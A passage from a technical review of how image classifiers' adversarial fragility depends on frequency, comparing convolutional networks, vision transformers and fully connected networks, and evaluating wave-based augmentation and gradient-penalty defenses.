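Networks trained on high frequencies alone had accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. Their test images included strong low frequencies that they had never seen, so the low accuracy doesn't show that high frequencies lack class information. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of low-pass and high-pass images and tested it on each kind separately. It classified 57.3% of the high-pass images correctly, although they contained only the highest 16 frequencies per axis.

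A network may also ignore useful frequencies. On MNIST images without the lowest 14 frequencies in each direction, a ResNet-18 reached 98.7% accuracy. The remaining frequencies must therefore carry enough information to recognize almost every digit, yet networks trained on ordinary MNIST images had large margins at high frequencies. **Class information makes fragility possible at a frequency, but doesn't guarantee it.**

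The labels, as well as the images, affect which frequencies a network learns. When Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, it learned low frequencies first. After one epoch, it classified about 40% of the training images correctly from waves with at most four cycles. With shuffled labels, it learned almost nothing from those waves, even after it had memorized most of the training set. The images and architecture were the same, so the early preference for low frequencies depended on how those frequencies were connected to the labels.

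### Attack spectra on different datasets

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The output of ordinary networks responded most to the high-frequency part of a perturbation on CIFAR-10, but to low and middle frequencies on the other two datasets. Attacks restricted to one frequency at a time showed the same difference.

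Maiya and colleagues measured how much the networks depended on each frequency band by removing random frequencies from the training images and testing on complete ones. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had little effect except on CIFAR-10.

Image size does not appear to explain these differences, even though the same number of cycles produces much finer stripes on a small image. Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures and trained new networks on them, and the attack spectra remained similar. The spectra were also similar for VGG-16.

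The results for CIFAR-10 are less consistent across studies. Maiya and colleagues found greater fragility at high frequencies, while *Hold me tight!* found fairly even margins across frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 networks are sensitive to both low and high frequencies, and TinyImageNet networks mainly to low ones. The studies agree that CIFAR-10 networks are more fragile at high frequencies than ImageNet networks, but not on whether high frequencies are where CIFAR-10 networks are most fragile.

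### The exception on MNIST

Ortega Caro and colleagues found that attacks on CIFAR-10 differed between network architectures, and the same differences appeared on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, however, the attack spectra looked alike for all four kinds of linear network.

They attribute this to a lack of useful high-frequency information in MNIST, and conclude that the architecture's bias must interact with the dataset. But the high-pass experiment shows that MNIST does contain such information, at least for a ResNet-18. A more likely reason is that low frequencies already separate the digits so well that networks need little else. Either way, small filters don't produce high-frequency fragility on every dataset.

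### Strength and usefulness together

The linear theory can describe how the data and training combine. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) examines weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. It shows that, for linear convolutional networks with full-width filters, weight decay puts the same kind of penalty on Fourier coefficients that gradient descent produces implicitly, with p = 2/L. This result holds for any loss function and extends to several channels and outputs.

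The simplest case has one layer and squared error. If the frequencies vary independently, the solution can be written as

β̂[k] = c[k] / (λ + τ[k])

where τ[k] is the average power of frequency k in the training images, and c[k] is its covariance with the label. Suppose a low frequency has a power of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, while a high frequency has a power of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.02. The high frequency is both fainter and less informative.

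| Weight decay λ | Weight on low frequency | Weight on high frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Without weight decay, the network amplifies the faint frequency and becomes four times as sensitive to it as to the other one. With enough weight decay, it is more sensitive to the other frequency instead. So the same images can make a network fragile at high or low frequencies, depending on how it is trained. This may be one reason results on CIFAR-10 differ.

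Godfrey and colleagues predicted that networks would be most sensitive to the strongest frequencies in their training images, and that more layers or more weight decay would strengthen this tendency. They tested this by measuring input gradients on CIFAR-10 and on a high-pass version with the lowest frequencies removed. For ReLU networks with full-width filters, sensitivity followed the spectrum of the images more closely as depth or weight decay increased. VGG networks trained on ordinary images were less sensitive to higher frequencies. Those trained on high-pass images were least sensitive near the cutoff and more sensitive to frequencies above and below it.

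The high sensitivity below the cutoff is surprising because the training images had no content at those frequencies. Many untrained networks were less sensitive there than trained ones, so the sensitivity wasn't left over from the initial weights. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that nonlinear layers, small filters and pooling cause it. Their predictions also sometimes failed for networks with skip connections.

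The training objective can reverse the effect of the data. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) studied contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. They proved that, for a simple set of alterations, an optimal network can select some frequencies and amplify each in inverse proportion to its average power. It therefore amplifies the faintest of these most, the opposite of what Godfrey and colleagues predicted for training with weight decay. The theory concerns learned representations, and Torralba and Weiss don't test attacks.

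A frequency's strength can affect learning even when that strength carries no class information, so the explanation based on class information alone is incomplete. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) created two classes of signals that had the same average power at every frequency and differed only in their phases. When all frequencies were equally strong, a single artificial neuron needed on the order of N³ examples to start learning the difference, where N is the signal length. With a spectrum like that of photographs, the number could grow almost in proportion to N.

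### Measurements of recent models

Two studies in 2025 measured frequency preferences in trained image models. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) examined CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They measured simplicity bias, a network's tendency to fit data with simple functions. To do this, they gradually replaced one frequency band of an image with the same band from an image of another class, and added up the changes in the model's score. They then divided the result for low frequencies by the result for high ones, and treated a higher ratio as a sign of stronger simplicity bias.

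After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.59 for a ResNet-50, 0.57 for a ResNet-101 and 3.18 for a vision transformer, so the model made a large difference even with the same fine-tuning data. The images used for the measurement also matter. Before fine-tuning, the ResNet-50's sensitivities imply a ratio of about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on medical images of tissue.

Within each architecture, the most strongly low-frequency versions were less robust to PGD attacks. For example, smoothing the ResNet-50's activation function raised its ratio from 1.59 to 2.39 and lowered its accuracy under attack from 41.2% to 26.6%. These robustness figures may be unreliable, because an iterative attack left the original ResNet-50 with 88.3% accuracy, while a one-step attack with the same budget left it with 53.9%. A properly tuned iterative attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a one-step attack.

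Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, measured the filters of a ResNet-18 instead. During training on CIFAR-10, the filters' high-frequency power grew to 5.5 times its initial value without weight decay, but to only 2.4 times with it. Lu concludes that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter. But weight decay shrinks all weights, and Lu didn't measure high-frequency power as a share of the total, so the filters may have become weaker overall without shifting toward low frequencies. Lu also didn't test adversarial attacks.

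Transformers and models trained on larger images also learn frequency preferences from their data. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found that both convolutional networks and transformers rely on particular frequency patterns in ImageNet, mostly ones related to texture. These patterns helped performance on new test sets that preserved texture but hurt it on sets that showed the same objects in other styles.

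### Separating the data from the architecture

The two explanations rest on different kinds of experiment.

| Study | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega Caro and colleagues | CIFAR-10 images | Filter width and weight sharing | Attack frequencies changed |
| Ortega Caro and colleagues | MNIST images | Filter width and weight sharing | No visible change |
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues | Architecture | Order or range of image frequencies | Fragile frequencies moved with the data |
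| Maiya and colleagues | Architecture | Dataset | Attack frequencies changed |
| Chang and colleagues | Fine-tuning images | Architecture | Balance of low and high sensitivity changed |

All five results fit an interaction in which the data determine which frequencies are useful and how strong they are, while architecture and training affect how much the network relies on each. The data alone can't explain why architecture had an effect on CIFAR-10, and if small filters always favored high frequencies, ImageNet networks wouldn't be fragile mainly at low and middle ones.

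An interaction can be made to fit almost any result, though, so it needs a more specific prediction, which flipped images could provide. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, small-kernel networks rely more on high frequencies than full-width networks do. If small filters inherently favor high frequencies, this should remain true when both are trained on flipped images. If small filters instead spread the weights to frequencies that are weak in the data, as the linear theory suggests, the small-kernel networks should then rely more on low frequencies than the full-width ones.

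## Fully connected networks and vision transformers compared

Experiments that change the images show how the data can change which frequencies a network is vulnerable to. To find out what convolution itself contributes, researchers also need networks without it. The two main candidates are fully connected networks and vision transformers, although a standard vision transformer still contains one convolutional layer.

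### A fully connected control

Tsuzuku and Sato trained a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on each of their five smaller datasets. They tested these networks with the same waves and amplitudes as the convolutional networks. In most cases, the fully connected networks' heat maps lacked the sharp fragile spots seen in those of the convolutional networks. They take this as evidence that the fragility comes from the architecture.

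A shorter training schedule doesn't explain the difference. LeNet trained for the same 50 epochs with the same learning rates, yet a single wave changed 63.3% of its labels on CIFAR-10.

Accuracy and margins are harder to rule out, because Tsuzuku and Sato report neither the fully connected network's accuracy nor its fool ratio under random noise. The fully connected ReLU network that Ortega Caro and colleagues trained reached only 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Low accuracy could bias the comparison in either direction. A network whose top two class scores are close changes labels easily. But a network that relies on a few coarse features may resist most small perturbations, whether or not they are waves.

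Data augmentation may also have affected the two architectures differently. Tsuzuku and Sato shifted the CIFAR training images at random by up to four pixels. Stripes with four cycles across a 32-pixel image repeat every eight pixels, so averaging them over the nine possible horizontal shifts leaves one ninth of their strength. A linear fully connected network would therefore learn little from them, while a convolutional network can detect stripes wherever they are. This can't explain the results on the other three datasets, whose images weren't shifted.

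A fair control would match the training images, augmentation and accuracy, and would also correct for general robustness. One way is to divide the length of the shortest wave that changes a label by the length of the shortest ℓ2 perturbation of any shape that does so. For a linear classifier with one input channel, this ratio is

‖β̂‖2 / (√2 · max |β̂[k]|)

The margin cancels out of the ratio. On a 32-by-32 image, the ratio is 1 if the classifier relies on a single wave and about 23 if it relies equally on all 1,024 frequencies.

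Even if the difference remained in such a test, sparse weights might not explain it. The fragile networks all had small filters, and in the linear networks studied by Ortega Caro and colleagues, small-filter weights had larger Fourier-ℓ1 norms than fully connected weights.

Weight sharing is another possible explanation. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a transformer, each with 4.6 to 4.9 million parameters, to tell an image of a vertical black stripe on gray from an image of a horizontal one. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed a perturbation of length 12.6 against the convolutional network, 25.1 against the fully connected network and 27.8 against the transformer.

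The perturbation for the convolutional network had stripes all over the image, while the one for the fully connected network had mainly a single stripe in the center. Repeating a pattern strengthens an attack when the network adds up evidence from every position. If an attacker splits a perturbation into four equally strong copies in different places, each copy has half the original L2 norm and half the effect, so together they have twice the original effect. Evenly repeated stripes are also concentrated in a few frequencies, which would make convolutional networks vulnerable to waves even if their weights weren't sparse.

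The experiment used only two training images, and the lengths are upper estimates. A second ℓ2 attack needed a length of 60.0 against the transformer, more than twice the length the first attack needed.

### Transformers on CIFAR-10

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels. They used the same attack as on their other networks, limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255. For all three patch sizes, the perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for a ResNet-18. Smaller patches led to perturbations with higher frequencies.

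They then gave each position its own patch-embedding weights, so the first layer no longer shared weights across the image. This moved the perturbations to even lower frequencies at every patch size.

| Patch size | Accuracy, shared weights | Accuracy, separate weights | Attack success, shared | Attack success, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.8% | 75.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
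| 8 | 78.4% | 74.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

The four-pixel networks provide the cleanest comparison because their accuracies are almost equal. The shift in frequency bias brought no useful robustness at this budget, since the attacks succeeded on nearly every image. With so few failures, the test also can't show whether one architecture is slightly more robust than another.

It is unclear how accurate the ResNet-18 was when Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked it. The text describes a network whose training stopped near 80% accuracy, to match the transformers, but the results table lists 92%. Attacks on a ResNet-18 move to higher frequencies as it trains, so if they attacked the 92% network, some of its difference from the transformers may come from longer training. If they attacked the 80% network, early stopping would have reduced the difference, which makes the result more convincing.

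Varying the patch size doesn't isolate the effect of filter width either, because it also changes the number of vectors that the transformer mixes. A 32×32-pixel image has 256 patches of 2×2 pixels but only 16 patches of 8×8 pixels.

Caro and colleagues later compared pretrained ImageNet models by the half-power frequency of attacks on them. Convolutional networks had the highest values, and transformers had lower ones. Models that combine convolution with attention were in between, as were models that apply fully connected layers to patches. Larger patches again led to lower frequencies. The pretrained models differed in training data and methods as well as architecture.

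### What patches and attention do to waves

A vision transformer usually multiplies every patch by the same weight matrix. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) describe this as a convolution whose filter size and stride both equal the patch width. The regions each filter covers therefore never overlap.

By the folding formula, a stride of 16 merges 256 input frequencies into each output frequency. On a 224-pixel image, a wave with 14 cycles repeats every 16 pixels, so it looks the same in every patch. It therefore changes every embedding vector in the same way, which is the lowest possible frequency on the grid of patches. The merged waves can still produce different patterns across channels. A 16×16 color patch contains 768 numbers, so an embedding with 768 channels need not lose any information. With 32×32 patches, it would have to compress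 3,072 numbers into 768.

Attention then multiplies all the vectors by a shared matrix and replaces each one with a weighted average of the results, using positive weights that add up to 1. Park and Kim (2022) argue in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* that this makes attention a low-pass filter. Suppose two patches have the values 1 and −1, and each gives 70% of its attention to itself and 30% to the other. The averages are 0.4 and −0.4, so the difference shrinks. If both values are 1, they stay at 1. A convolution can do the opposite because its weights can be negative. With weights of 1 and −1, it removes the shared value and doubles the difference.

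Positive weights don't guarantee strong smoothing, though. Two patches that attend only to each other just swap values. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis (2022)* argues that attention still loses high frequencies as depth increases. According to its theory, multiple attention heads, skip connections and the fully connected layers between attention layers can only slow the loss, because they amplify low and high frequencies equally.

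Park and Kim's measurements on ImageNet only partly agree. Attention usually reduced high frequencies, but the fully connected layers, which are nonlinear, increased them. In the earliest layers, even attention increased high frequencies.

Attention also smooths differences between patches, not between the pixels within a patch. A wave with 14 cycles changes every vector equally, so averaging the vectors doesn't remove the change. A transformer that resists such a wave must have learned to suppress it in the patch embedding or later layers. Low-pass attention therefore doesn't fully explain resistance to fine pixel patterns.

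Park and Kim tested a ResNet and a vision transformer with random noise confined to narrow frequency bands. The ResNet lost more accuracy to high-frequency noise, and the vision transformer lost more to low-frequency noise. These tests measure average damage, not the worst case.

### Which part of an attack does the harm

Shao and colleagues ran a 40-step gradient attack on ImageNet networks, then split each finished perturbation into low and high frequencies using the discrete cosine transform. The table gives accuracy in percent when each pixel can change by at most 0.003, about three quarters of a brightness level.

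| Network | Unperturbed | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 64.3 | 53.1 | 14.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 64.1 | 62.3 | 23.4 |
| ViT-B/16 behind a ResNet | 84.0 | 81.4 | 29.2 | 8.4 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 64.7 | 32.5 | 10.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 79.0 | 24.4 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

(For MLP-Mixer and ConvNeXt, the last column uses Shao and colleagues' separate results for the gradient attack, because their frequency table repeats the AutoAttack results there.)

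The low-frequency part lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 and the ResNet-50 by about 11 points each. The high-frequency part lowered the transformer's accuracy by 23 points and the ResNet's by 61. So the two models were about equally fragile at low frequencies, but this transformer was much less fragile at high ones. A larger low-frequency share in the attack spectrum can simply mean that the model is less vulnerable at high frequencies.

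Two other models help narrow down the cause of the difference. Putting a ResNet in front of ViT-B/16 raised ordinary accuracy but made the high-frequency part far more harmful. MLP-Mixer uses patches of the same size as ViT-B/16 but replaces attention with fully connected layers, whose weights can be negative. It was also much more fragile to the high-frequency part, so patches alone don't seem to provide the transformer's resistance. But MLP-Mixer was trained only on ImageNet, while ViT-B/16 was first trained on a larger collection, so attention isn't the only difference between them.

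ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network that uses larger filters, patch-like inputs and other features from transformers. Its resistance to the high-frequency part was much closer to the ResNet's than to the transformer's.

Shao and colleagues filtered the perturbations after generating them, so their results don't show how well an attack restricted to low or high frequencies from the start would work. The low-frequency part contains only 2% of the coefficients, so its norm may be much smaller than that of the rest. If the high-frequency filter keeps the opposite corner of the grid, as its size suggests, about a quarter of the coefficients are in neither part, including those for fine stripes that run almost horizontally or vertically.

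On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that the lowest frequencies of attacks were almost harmless to convolutional networks, but that low frequencies still made transformers less accurate. They attacked ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B with 20 gradient steps at 8/255. After the same filtering left only low frequencies in the images, these networks were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. The patterns were similar on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with three other attacks.

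Both studies found high frequencies more important in attacks on convolutional networks. Their results differ on whether low-frequency changes harm transformers more, but Chen and colleagues' perturbations were about ten times as large. Image size may matter too, because ViT-B/16 usually takes 224-pixel images. If Chen and colleagues enlarged the 32-pixel images to that size, all the original detail would lie in the lowest seventh of the frequencies along each axis, so "low frequency" would refer to different image detail for the two kinds of network.

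### Attacks on amplitude and phase

The pixel attacks in these studies may themselves favor one architecture. To check this, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, compared three attacks on ImageNet networks. One added a perturbation to the pixels, one multiplied the amplitude of each Fourier coefficient by a chosen factor, and one changed only the phases. All three minimized

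λ · ‖x′ − x‖2 − loss

where x′ is the attacked image, and λ sets how much the attack avoids visible changes. They varied λ from 1 to one million, with up to 1,000 steps per attack, and compared success rates at equal image quality.

The pixel attack worked best on two ResNets, while the phase attack worked best on two vision transformers and Swin-B. When success rates were fairly high, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to the pixel attack, but less robust to the other two attacks. This pattern disappeared when the root-mean-square change was below about one brightness level.

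The phase attack distorted mainly high frequencies when it targeted a ResNet-50 and low frequencies when it targeted the transformers. When Kim and colleagues limited the phase changes to one frequency band, high-frequency changes worked better than unrestricted ones on the ResNet-50 but were the least effective option on ViT-B. The unrestricted search could have made the same changes as the high-frequency one, so it must have missed some effective perturbations against the ResNet-50.

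Phase changes also affect low frequencies most in photographs, whichever network is attacked, because low-frequency waves usually have larger amplitudes. Changing the phase of a wave with amplitude A by an angle φ adds a wave of amplitude 2A·sin(φ/2). With φ = 0.1, a wave of 10 brightness levels changes by one level, while a faint wave of 0.1 levels changes by 0.01. The phase attack's success against transformers therefore supports the idea that they are vulnerable to low-frequency changes, but it doesn't show that phase itself is a special weakness.

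*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners (2021)* reports nearly the opposite pattern. Its DeepFool perturbations spread across almost the whole spectrum on a vision transformer, but stayed around low frequencies on a ResNet-50 and on BiT, a larger residual network. The ResNet result is consistent with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who also used DeepFool and found small margins at low frequencies on ImageNet.

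The choice of attack may explain part of the conflict. DeepFool minimizes the perturbation's ℓ2 length, while most of the attacks that found high-frequency perturbations on convolutional networks limited how much each pixel could change, which can alter the spectrum considerably. Running both kinds of attack on the same ResNet and transformer would show whether the architecture ranking depends on the norm.

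### Training data and recipe

Extra pretraining data doesn't seem to explain why ordinary vision transformers resist small pixel attacks better. Benz and colleagues attacked networks with 20 gradient steps and a limit of 0.3 brightness levels. Their success rate also counts images that the network misclassified before the attack, so the table subtracts those mistakes.

| Network | Training data | Misclassified before attack | Misclassified under attack | Increase |
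|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 9.3% | 63.6% | 54.3 points |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 14.4% | 68.3% | 53.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet only | 7.0% | 86.3% | 79.3 points |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, hardly changed the increase in errors, and the transformer trained only on ImageNet still did much better than the ResNet-50. Shao and colleagues also found no benefit from pretraining convolutional networks on up to 940 million images. Kim and colleagues, however, found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped ViT-B against stronger attacks, especially those on amplitude and phase, but not against very small ones.

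The training recipe (optimizer, augmentation, regularization and schedule) has a clearer effect. Shao and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when the weights change slightly. When AutoAttack could change each pixel by at most 0.001, this network had 59.8% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for the usual ViT-B/16 and 15.9% for ConvNeXt-S. The sharpness-aware network had no large-scale pretraining, so more data can't explain its advantage. At a limit of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels, accuracy fell to almost zero for all the networks.

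Swin-S, another transformer, reached only 7.9% at the smaller limit, less than a ResNet-50's 13.2%. Using attention doesn't guarantee more robustness than convolution.

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs? (2021)* found that the transformers' advantage disappeared once convolutional networks were trained with the transformers' recipe. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers (2025)*, the comparison matched a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, and trained both with the same optimizer, augmentation and schedule. The transformers still did better on unusual images, such as corrupted or stylized ones, and that advantage seemed to come from the architecture.

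Shao and colleagues instead chose networks that their designers had tuned separately, because a shared training recipe might suit one architecture better than another. A shared recipe helps isolate the effect of architecture, while separate tuning compares the models people are likely to use. With either approach, researchers still need to measure vulnerability by frequency, since two networks can be equally accurate under attack but vulnerable to perturbations at different frequencies.

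Some evidence shows that training can also change which frequencies a network is sensitive to. DeiT-S was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, and in Kim and colleagues' tests it was more vulnerable to pixel changes than to phase changes, like the ResNets. A version trained without this imitation was more vulnerable to phase changes, like the other transformers. The two versions had nearly the same architecture, so DeiT-S probably acquired some of its sensitivity to particular frequencies from the convolutional network.

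Chen and colleagues found the reverse effect in convolutional networks. After adversarial training, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet became more vulnerable to the low- and middle-frequency parts of attacks, much like the transformers. An attack spectrum alone therefore can't show whether a network uses convolution. The training method in *FastDINOv2* also lowered errors at many frequencies but raised them at others.

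### Large pretrained encoders

Recent work on large encoders has mostly measured how they represent frequencies, not how attackers exploit them. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, examined two CLIP transformers and DINOv2 with frozen weights. At several depths, they trained a linear model to predict how much of an image's energy lay in each of 12 frequency bands. The predictions were poor for all but the lowest band directly after the patch embedding, best in the middle of the network, and worse at the output.

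The early predictions could be poor even if the patch embedding keeps high frequencies. Kitessa and Zhao averaged the embedded patches over the whole image, which cancels any wave whose effects on different patches add up to zero. Energy also depends on squared amplitudes, which a linear model can't generally calculate from a linear embedding. Later layers are nonlinear and can make the same information easier for a linear model to use. The better predictions in the middle layers show that these transformers don't simply lose more high-frequency information with every layer.

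For vision-language models, *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* takes the Fourier transform of the attention from a question to different parts of an image. Only 3–5% of the attention's power fell in the highest frequency band, which the paper uses to explain why high-frequency corruptions usually changed answers least.

But the attention map has only one value per image patch, so on a grid of 12 by 16 patches it can represent at most eight cycles along the longer side. A much finer wave in the image can still change every patch vector, even if the attention map is smooth. The low share in the top band therefore describes how finely the model selects regions, and is weak evidence of how it would respond to an attack with fine stripes.

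## Changing frequency sensitivity through augmentation and regularization

Heat maps and attack spectra show which frequencies a network is vulnerable to, but not whether reducing its sensitivity to them would make it safer. Researchers can test this by training networks to be less sensitive at chosen frequencies, then measuring their errors under single-wave perturbations and their accuracy on corrupted photographs and under a strong attack that searches for the worst perturbation. Several methods greatly reduce the errors from single waves and corruptions, but most of the studies did not measure accuracy under a strong attack.

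### Random waves in the training images

The most direct method is to add waves to the training images. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) did this within AugMix, which makes several altered copies of an image and blends them with the original. Each copy goes through one to three random operations, such as rotating or shearing, and they included adding a wave among the options. They drew each wave's frequency, direction, phase and strength at random, limiting its ℓ2 norm to 2 per channel. The loss also penalized differences between the network's predictions for altered versions of the same image.

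The wave's distance from zero frequency was drawn uniformly, because a uniform choice among all waves would mostly give high frequencies. On a 32-by-32 image, sampling by distance makes each wave in the innermost ring about ten times as likely to be chosen as each wave in the fifteenth.

The table gives error rates in percent for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The worst wave is the one that causes the most errors when added to every image in the test set. A wave with an L2 norm of 1 has an amplitude of about 11 brightness levels, close to the 10 used in Tsuzuku and Sato's attack.

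| Test images | Ordinary augmentation | AugMix | AugMix with waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Common corruptions | 27.0 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| Average wave, length 1 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Worst wave, length 1 | 83 | 38 | 8 |
| Average wave, length 4 | 68 | 53 | 19 |
| Worst wave, length 4 | 90 | 90 | 44 |

The protection extended to waves twice as long as any in training. Adding waves to AugMix cut the error under the worst wave of length 1 from 38% to 8%, but it lowered the error on corrupted images by only one percentage point. Sensitivity to single waves therefore explains little of the error that remains on corrupted images with AugMix. The small gain does seem to come from the waves themselves, since adding brightness, color, contrast and sharpness changes instead left the error on corrupted images at 10.9%.

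The pruned networks that Ueno and colleagues tested also show a loose link between heat-map error and accuracy on corrupted images. Optimal Brain Damage and Hessian-Aware Pruning both raised the average error on the heat map by 5.0%, but accuracy was lower on corrupted images than on unperturbed ones by 18.1 points with Optimal Brain Damage and 19.9 points with Hessian-Aware Pruning.

### A separate path for images with waves

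Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, add stronger waves and process them partly separately. For each training image, they

1. draw a frequency between 1 and the image width, and a direction, uniformly for each color channel;
2. build a wave of ℓ2 length 1 and multiply it by a strength from an exponential distribution, so most waves are weak but a few are very strong;
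3. add the three waves to their channels and clip the pixels to the valid range;
4. train on both the ordinary image and the image with waves.

The loss is the average of the usual classification losses on the two images:

½ [loss(ordinary image) + loss(image with waves)]

The network applies the same filters to both kinds of image but uses separate batch normalization for each, because the strong waves would otherwise distort the statistics for ordinary images. At test time, it uses only the normalization for ordinary images.

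If the frequency is the number of cycles across the image, much of the upper half of its range is too high for the pixel grid to represent and aliases to lower frequencies. A wave with a fractional number of cycles also spreads over several Fourier coefficients. The training therefore covers the spectrum broadly rather than changing exactly one frequency at a time.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, without and with the waves. CCT is a transformer with convolutional input layers, and PRIME is a strong mixture of random image transformations.

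| Network | Other augmentation | Unperturbed | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 68.9 → 68.2 | 32.9 → 35.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 75.6 → 76.5 | 39.2 → 46.2 |
| ResNet-50 | PRIME | 72.1 → 74.5 | 49.2 → 53.9 |
| CCT | Standard | 76.4 → 76.9 | 43.9 → 51.9 |

Without the separate path, a ResNet-18 trained only on images with waves, using ordinary batch normalization, gained just 0.4 points of accuracy on corrupted images and lost 2.2 on unperturbed images. However, the full method doubles the computation because it processes two versions of every image. A control that trains on a second set of ordinary images would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training.

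Vaish and colleagues report similar gains on another set of corruptions, but that set includes single-frequency stripes and concentric sine waves. Because these resemble the training waves, the standard corruptions in the table are a fairer test. In the heat maps, adding waves to PRIME or to another augmentation method reduced errors most at middle and high frequencies.

Vaish and colleagues call their images adversarial, but they choose the waves at random instead of searching for damaging ones. They used a PGD attack only to compare how a network represents differently altered copies of three images, and they don't report accuracy under attack. Searching doesn't seem necessary, at least for corruptions. AugMax, which searches for the most difficult combination of image changes, reached 36.5% on corrupted ImageNet images with a ResNet-18, while random waves reached 36.8% with the same consistency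 loss and much less computation.

### Why mixtures of waves may still work

A model with a flat heat map can still be vulnerable to a small adversarial perturbation. For example, a linear classifier that uses only the top-left pixel of a 32-by-32 grayscale image has equally strong weights at every frequency, so its heat map is almost flat. A wave of length 4 can change this pixel by at most 45 brightness levels. An attacker who changes the pixel directly gets the same effect with a perturbation of length 0.18, about 23 times shorter. That one-pixel change is a sum of waves at all 1,024 frequencies, with their phases aligned.

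Training a network against single Fourier waves limits the damage each frequency can do alone, but an attacker can still combine many small effects. Such training may even spread the network's sensitivity over more frequencies, which lowers the peaks on the heat map without necessarily weakening the strongest attack that combines frequencies.

Random waves also differ less from random noise than they appear to. If a linear model trains with squared error, adding a wave of length v at frequency k with a random phase raises the expected loss by

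v² · |β̂[k]|²

The penalty, averaged equally over all 1,024 frequencies, is v²‖β‖2²/1,024. Gaussian noise with the same average squared length adds exactly the same penalty. In this simple case, both methods just keep the ℓ2 norm of the weights small.

The choice of frequencies makes a difference in practice. Soklaski and colleagues drew low-frequency waves unusually often, which shifts the penalty toward low frequencies. This may be why their network improved across the whole heat map, whereas training with Gaussian noise made networks more fragile at the lowest frequencies. Nonlinear networks may also respond differently to one strong wave than to noise of the same norm spread over the whole spectrum.

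Soklaski and colleagues leave open whether their training protects against other universal perturbations, or against corruptions made of many waves. One could test this by attacking networks trained with and without waves, using mixtures of 1, 4, 16 and 64 waves with the same total ℓ2 length and phases taken from the gradient. If the protection is specific to single waves, the wave-trained network's advantage should shrink as the number of waves grows. Running AutoAttack on both networks would then test whether any advantage remains against unrestricted perturbations.

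### Penalizing the gradient in chosen bands

Krishnamachari and colleagues change a network's sensitivity without altering its training images. They measure what share of the input gradient's power falls in each frequency ring, and add a penalty to the loss:

classification loss + λ · (share of gradient power in unwanted rings)

For images N pixels wide, the low-frequency version penalizes rings beyond N/6 cycles, or about 5 cycles on CIFAR-10 and 37 on ImageNet. The middle-frequency version penalizes everything outside the range from N/6 to N/3, and the high-frequency version penalizes everything below N/3. A fourth version encourages equal shares in all rings out to N/2. The penalty depends on the gradient, so each training step needs an extra backpropagation pass.

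Because the penalty depends on each band's share of the sensitivity, a network can reduce it by moving sensitivity to another band instead of becoming less sensitive overall. This shift can even make a classifier more fragile. In the earlier two-pixel example, a penalty that moved all the weight from the mean to the fastest wave would halve the robust ε for the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack, because the training signal is weaker at that frequency.

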